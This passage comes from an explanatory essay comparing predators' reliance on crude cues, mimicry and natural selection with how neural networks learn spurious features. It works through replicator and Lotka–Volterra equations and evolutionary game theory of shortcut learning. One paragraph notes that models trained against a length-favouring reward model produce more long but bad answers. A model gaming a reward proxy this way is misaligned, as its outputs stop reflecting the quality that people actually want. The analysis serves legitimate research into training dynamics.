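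In the model, two equally salient traits each get half the strength, so a mimic with only one of them should get less protection. *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* (2015) tested this by manipulating salience in artificial prey, much as Hermann and colleagues amplified features. A mimic needed both traits for protection when they were equally salient, but when one was more salient, that trait was enough.

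Salience differs somewhat from availability, however. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (2023) suggests that birds may favour colour because pattern and shape are less reliable when seen from different distances and angles. If so, the preference partly reflects how predictive colour has been in the past. Salience can also depend on the outcome. Rats readily associate a taste with nausea and a light with an electric shock, but not a taste with a shock or a light with nausea. In *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry*, bumblebees ignored other cues when blue signalled sugar, but not when it signalled something unpleasant. In a network trained from scratch, by contrast, swapping the names of two classes does not change which features the network uses.

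Birds may still be able to use the overshadowed traits. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, trained wild great tits to find mealworms in dishes marked with a printed fly and not in those marked with a printed wasp. They then added dishes marked with mimics, all containing mealworms. Some mimics were closer to the wasp than any real hoverfly appears to be. After about ten days, the birds were choosing every kind of mimic before the wasps. The mimics varied in colour, size, pattern and shape together, so the result does not show which differences the birds used.

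A second experiment varied colour, size, pattern and shape separately. Thirty newly hatched chicks first learned that flies meant food and wasps did not. They then hesitated for a median of 0.86 seconds before attacking a fly and 1.28 seconds before attacking a wasp. Colour had the clearest effect on how long they hesitated over a mimic, followed by size. Pattern and shape had weaker effects.

How closely an insect must resemble a wasp to deter a predator also depends on the predator. A model insect halfway between fly and wasp deterred praying mantises and crab spiders as much as a wasp did, but for jumping spiders the model had to be three-quarters wasp. This resembles the finding that pretraining changes which features a network can easily extract. But the experiments had to use different methods for different predators, and differences in hunger or caution could also explain some of the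 results.

### Costs matter only where errors persist

The smoke detector principle applies to a network only if the network keeps making errors. In the bell-curve model, making misses ten times as harmful lowers the threshold by about 2.3/d, where d is the distance between the two averages. If d is 2, the threshold moves by 1.15, and many more noises trigger flight. If d is 10, it moves by only 0.23, through a region with almost no noises of either kind, so behaviour hardly changes.

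A network that has memorized its training examples no longer makes errors on them, so weighting one class's errors more heavily eventually has no effect. The network will still make errors on new examples, but those errors play no part in training. An animal keeps hearing new noises from sources whose sounds overlap, so it keeps making errors, and the harm done by each kind of error continues to matter.

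Even where such harms matter, they don't necessarily favour a better cue. Missing a predator does great harm however the predator sounds, so that harm depends on the class. A male beetle that dies on a bottle is harmed by following a misleading cue, but bottles have existed for only a tiny part of the species' history.

### The price of a better cue

An animal has to grow and maintain the organs it uses to detect things. Suppose that 10% of noises come from predators, and that the losses from fleeing and from being caught are the same as before. If the averages for predator noises and other noises are two standard deviations apart, an animal using the best threshold loses about 152 units per noise, counting both flights and misses. Better hearing that doubled this separation would reduce the loss to about 44 units. The improvement would benefit the animal only if the extra ears and brain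 tissue used up less than the 108 units saved per noise. Otherwise the animal would do better with the cruder detector, however long its species had to evolve.

A network of fixed size performs essentially the same calculations on each input whichever features it uses. A feature that is hard to extract may take longer to learn, but the ordinary loss does not penalize using it. The closest thing to such a penalty is a preference for small weights, which penalizes using a faint feature more than a strong one, as in the minimum-norm example. This penalty depends on the scale of the feature, not on how much computation it takes to extract.

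An animal's reliance on a crude cue may therefore be the best design available to it. This justification is weaker for a network, which may already compute a better feature. Retraining the last layer could make the network use that feature without adding any computation per prediction.

### When the other side adapts

Predators' reliance on a cue can also make the cue less reliable. If birds avoid anything with a wasp's colours, harmless insects with those colours survive better and become more common. Suppose that a sting harms a bird as much as five meals benefit it. The bird should then avoid the colours until mimics outnumber wasps by five to one. Beyond that point, it does better to attack or to find another way of telling the insects apart. Taylor and colleagues note that predators may start to use other traits once mimics closely match the wasp in the most salient one.

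The species being copied can change as well. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) studies African cuckoos, which lay closely matching eggs in other birds' nests. The hosts' eggs carry distinctive "signatures" that are an effective defence even against very good copies, because a cuckoo's egg may look right for the host species but wrong in a particular nest.

A fixed dataset does not change in response to the network trained on it. If the background matches the label in 95% of the photographs, that share stays the same however much the network relies on the background. Reward models are closer to the biological case, because developers train another model to score highly on them. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, that training produces more long answers, including bad ones, and length becomes a worse guide to quality.

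## Whether training resembles natural selection

Natural selection and gradient descent can both produce detectors that rely on crude cues, but different processes can have similar results, so this alone does not show that the two are alike. If they follow the same rules, biologists' findings about which variants spread through a population could help predict which features survive training.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a broader version that needs neither a population nor reproduction. Its conditions are that a single system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the one before it.

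Several things could take the organism's place in training, though none fits perfectly.

| What might be selected | Source of variation | What would count as success | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Differences in availability and predictivity | A larger effect on the output | Features do not make copies of themselves |
| Neurons | Random starting weights | Larger weights | Training alters neurons instead of replacing them |
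| Subnetworks | The feature each one computes | A larger share of the total weight | Subnetworks may not exist until training creates them |
| Whole networks | Different starting weights or data | A developer keeps the network | Developers often train only one |

Choosing among whole networks is selection in the ordinary sense. A developer might train 30 networks from different starting weights and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. If those data have the same spurious correlation as the training data, the choice can favour a network that relies on it. But features compete within a single network, so features and neurons are more interesting candidates for the units of selection.

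### Early growth and the replicator equation

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition*, the first in a planned series on natural selection and AI, writes it as

p_i(t + 1) = p_i(t) × w_i / w̄,

where p_i is the share of type i in the population, w_i is its fitness (here, its average number of offspring), and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. If 10% of a population has a fitness of 1.2 and the rest have a fitness of 1, the average is 1.02, and the fitter type's share rises to 11.8% in the next generation. With two types and a small advantage s, the equation becomes

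dp/dt = sp(1 − p).

Early feature growth has exactly this form in the two-layer linear network described earlier, where a feature's effective weight u grows as du/dt = 2cu and c is the feature's correlation with the label. Let p be the first feature's share of the combined weight of two features. Then

dp/dt = 2(c₁ − c₂)p(1 − p),

so the advantage s is twice the difference in correlation. If the features are right 80% and 65% of the time, the values of c are 0.6 and 0.3. Starting from equal weights, the better feature has 95% of the total after 5 units of time. A more available feature has a proportionally larger growth rate, so availability adds to fitness in the same way as predictivity.

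How closely training resembles natural selection depends on the number of layers. With one layer, each weight grows at a constant rate regardless of its size, so the better feature's share levels off at two-thirds. With three layers, growth per unit of weight increases with the weight, as if a type became fitter as it became more common.

The replicator form also breaks down as the weights become large. In the replicator equation, the fitter type's share approaches 100%. Under squared error, two uncorrelated features instead level off at their own values of c, so the weaker one keeps a third of the total weight. If the features have a correlation of ρ with each other, the first one follows

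du₁/dt = 2u₁(c₁ − u₁ − ρu₂),

and the second follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped. Ecologists know these as the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which describe two species that share part of their food supply.

For a core feature that is always right and a spurious feature that is right 95% of the time, ρ is 0.9. Once the spurious feature's weight has settled, the core feature still grows at 19% of its original rate, so it can invade. The spurious feature then dies out, but its weight shrinks only as 1/t, because the push against it weakens as the weight gets smaller. Under logistic loss, as explained earlier, the spurious feature does not die out.

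*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of competition in networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks arrange the numbers around circles, each with its own frequency, which sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. Many circles are present at the start, but only a few survive training. Circles with stronger initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive, and more circles survived when the network used more dimensions to represent each number.

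The Lotka–Volterra equations inspired the analysis, but linear differential equations described the circles' growth well. In a Lotka–Volterra model, a species' growth is always proportional to its own size, but in a linear model it need not be. The results are therefore better evidence that the circles compete for limited room than that they follow the Lotka–Volterra equations.

### Training examples as players

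*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply evolutionary theory to shortcuts. In its model, the population consists of training examples rather than features. Each example has one of two strategies, depending on whether its gradient mainly trains a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork. An example's payoff is how much an update lowers its loss, so it does best when most other examples have the same strategy.

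At the start of training, the payoffs are proportional to the following numbers, where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much each strategy also affects the other subnetwork.

| Strategy of the example | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | −γ |
| Shortcut | γ | 1 |

If a share α of the examples follows the core strategy, the average payoff is α − γ(1 − α) for the core strategy and γα + (1 − α) for the shortcut strategy. The core strategy has the higher payoff only when α is above (1 + γ)/2, which is 75% when γ is 0.5. The share of examples following the strategy with the higher payoff grows, so the population ends up either all core or all shortcut.

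To find which outcome is more stable, Li and colleagues let each example occasionally switch in error. With 100 examples and γ at 0.5, about 75 must switch at nearly the same time to leave the all-shortcut state, but only about 25 to leave the all-core state. As these errors become rarer, the population therefore spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state. The paper obtains this result for full-batch training, where every update uses all the examples.

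In mini-batch training, an example's payoff depends only on the other examples in its batch, so a few core examples that happen to share a batch can have higher payoffs than shortcut examples in other batches. This requires the shortcut subnetwork to be trained enough already that further gains from it are small. The number of mistakes needed to leave the all-shortcut state depends on the batch size, while the number needed to leave the all-core state grows with the dataset. The core strategy is therefore the stable one when the dataset is large enough.

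Both theorems describe infinitely long training with vanishingly rare mistakes. With batches of 128, escaping the shortcut would require roughly a whole batch of core examples to appear together by mistake, which could take far longer than any real training run. The theorems show which state is more stable in the long run, but not which state a network will be in when training stops.

The full-batch result also depends on the signs in the table. Li and colleagues assume that the two strategies' gradients are at right angles, so one of the γ terms must be negative, but it could be either one. Swapping the signs would lower the threshold from (1 + γ)/2 to (1 − γ)/2, which is 25% when γ is 0.5, and would give the core strategy the advantage at the start of training.

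An even larger assumption is that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, each able to recognize its feature, and that the connections between them have little effect. The model can therefore describe how training is divided between two existing solutions, but not how a network first finds the core solution. Li and colleagues tested the assumption by refitting the last layer of a network on coloured digits, once to predict the digit category and once to predict the colour. Three of the 32 neurons received substantial weight for the digit, and a different neuron did for the colour. But a neuron picked at random would have a 91% chance of not being among those three, so the test provides almost no evidence for separate subnetworks.

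The paper also assumes its rule for switching strategies rather than deriving it from gradient descent. Li and colleagues call the continuous version of this rule a replicator flow, but it lacks the factor α(1 − α) from the replicator equation. Without that factor, a strategy's growth does not depend on how many examples already follow it, so even a strategy with no followers can spread.

Noise in the data enters the model as a factor e^(−τt) that increasingly slows the training of both subnetworks, because the network memorizes more and more noise instead. In simulations that gave the shortcut subnetwork a head start of 0.4 to 0.02, the core subnetwork overtook it when τ was 0.3 but not when τ was 0.8. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a larger τ halts training earlier and leaves the core subnetwork less time to catch up.

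The experiments on coloured digits provide some independent support. Adding noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and using smaller batches reduced it, which agrees with the evidence on batch size in an earlier section. The examples' gradients separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit category after training with batches of 128. The accuracies of 97.1% and 98.1% on new images are weaker evidence, because those images had the same colour correlation as the training set. Small batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, so these results could have causes unrelated to the game.

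### The arrival of the frequent

Selection can act only on variants that have already arisen. Some traits arise much more often than others because many different genetic sequences produce them. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied this in RNA, a molecule whose sequence of chemical letters determines how it folds. There are about 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of length 20, but they fold into only 11,219 shapes, and most of the sequences fold into a small fraction of those shapes.

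The time a simulated population took to find a new shape was roughly inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation would produce it. Populations found the most common shapes in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had not found more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced.

In a second simulation, with sequences of length 12, a population of 1,000 started with one shape and could evolve either of two fitter ones. A mutation had a 6.7% chance of producing the first and a 0.15% chance of producing the second. The common shape usually took over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it arose far more often. By a rough calculation, a single new mutant's chance of taking over is about twice its fitness advantage, so a shape's rate of takeover is proportional to how often it arises times its advantage. The rare shape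 would need about 45 times the common one's advantage to take over at the same rate.

This resembles the condition for early feature growth, where the product of availability and correlation determines which feature leads. In both cases, a variant that is easy to produce can beat a more useful one, but for different reasons. In the RNA simulation, the fitter shape often loses because it has not appeared yet or has appeared too few times. In the two-layer network, both features are present from the first step, and the more available one leads because it grows faster.

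Untrained networks are a closer parallel. Teney and colleagues found that almost all ReLU networks with random weights compute simple functions, much as random sequences mostly fold into common shapes. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) list a strong bias towards simple traits among the properties that many biological systems share. They also cite evidence that random RNA sequences predict the properties of natural RNA molecules well, which suggests that common shapes are often fit enough. Although the bias can be an obstacle, it helped populations reach the fittest trait in other simulations they review, even when researchers assigned fitness to traits at random.

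Training also differs from natural selection in what happens after the common variant wins. In the length-12 simulation, no single mutation leads from the common shape to the rare one, so a population that has settled on the common shape is stuck on a local peak. A network that has learned a shortcut can still learn the core feature later, as Qiu and colleagues' networks did, because it still has a gradient towards that feature as long as it has not memorized the counterexamples.

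### Overfitting in a population

Selection can also prevent overfitting without any direct penalty on complexity. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) starts from the fact that the replicator equation is mathematically the same as Bayesian updating. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to how well the hypothesis predicted the latest evidence.

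Researchers simulated populations of functions that map an environmental cue to a response. The functions belonged to classes with different numbers of adjustable parameters, and a function with a fixed number of parameters determined the best response. Within a single generation, the fittest function usually came from the most complex class. Over many generations, however, the class that took over usually had about as many parameters as the function that determined the best response.

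Complex function classes failed because a different member was fittest in each generation. Functions that fitted one generation's noise did badly in the next, and long-run growth depends on the product of a type's fitness over many generations, not its average. A type whose fitness alternates between 1.8 and 0.5 averages 1.15 but shrinks by 10% every two generations, while a type with a constant fitness of 1 stays the same size.

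Simpler classes of functions did better at first because a random simple function was fitter on average than a random complex one. If the environment changed often enough, the best complex functions never had time to spread, and the simple classes stayed ahead. This resembles the description-length account of training, in which simple rules win when data are scarce and better but more complex rules win later.

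The mechanism would do little to protect an ordinary classifier. In the simulations, every generation brings new noise, so a function that fits the old noise loses its advantage. When a network trains on a fixed dataset, the noise is the same on every pass, so memorizing it continues to lower the loss. Spurious features also differ from the noise in the simulations because they remain useful throughout training. The simulations include no mutation, so they show how selection acts on existing functions, not how a single network acquires new ones.

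### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection. To show what such selection can do, he considers a lock with 23 letter wheels. At one guess per second, finding the right combination by chance would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each letter once it is right reduces this to about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

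In a neural network, the weights correspond to the letters. Arthur says that weights far from their best values have large gradients and change quickly, while those near their best values change slowly and so persist. He considers the objection that the changes are not random, since the gradient determines their direction, and replies that including biased search does little harm. He compares it to selective breeding, where people control the variation in the offspring.

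The objection is stronger than the reply suggests. A breeder chooses among variants that arose by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change every weight at once. Full-batch gradient descent involves no randomness after the starting weights are set. Li and colleagues' network reached 100% training accuracy this way, so selection among random changes cannot explain its success.

Persistence is also an unreliable sign of a good weight. In the two-layer linear network, the core feature's weights change slowly at first because they start close to zero, even though they are far from their best values. The spurious feature's weights then stay where the gradients from the majority examples and the counterexamples cancel.

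Training and natural selection can nevertheless be equivalent under special conditions. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. The procedure keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU. Changes that lower the loss are therefore kept more often, so the weights move downhill on average. When the random changes are very small, with standard deviation σ, this average movement is the same as gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

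The absence of a population is therefore not a decisive difference, since the equivalence holds for a single network. It holds only on average, however, and any one run contains a lot of random movement. If the procedure keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, each attempt in a network with a million weights moves the weights downhill by about 0.4σ on average, compared with about 700σ of random movement in other directions. Whitelam and colleagues also note that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those in which networks communicate or change their structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

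According to *Fruit of Preterition*, selection can reliably act on a fitness difference s only if s times the effective population size is at least 1. In an effective population of 1,000, an advantage below 0.1% therefore spreads little better than it would by chance. Full-batch gradient descent has no such threshold. A core feature that has lost 99.9% of its training signal still grows, but a thousand times more slowly.

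### Which predictions carry over

In a debate about whether AI systems would suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argued that lessons from evolution apply to AI only where the same mechanism operates. By that standard, the best-supported predictions for spurious features are that small early advantages compound and that ease of production can matter more than usefulness. The equations support the first prediction, and the amplification experiments of Hermann and colleagues support the second. But the growth equations for networks already imply both, so the analogy adds intuition here but no new evidence.

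Ding and colleagues found support for the prediction that more room allows more representations to survive, though only for modular addition, where every circular representation helps solve the same task. Their result does not show that a larger classifier would keep more core features, and Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks could rely more on spurious ones.

Qiu and colleagues' networks kept their spurious neurons, so the analogy with natural selection does not justify predicting that the losing feature disappears. The more useful feature also does not always win in the end, because a network that has memorized the counterexamples to the spurious feature gains little from learning the more useful one.

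When the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, its average downhill speed does not depend on the size of the gradient. Once the spurious feature has settled, the remaining gradient points mostly towards the core feature, so a small core signal should delay learning of that feature less than in ordinary gradient descent, unless random movement overwhelms that signal. This prediction remains open, and training small networks both ways on the same data, with a spurious feature that is right 99% of the time, would test it.
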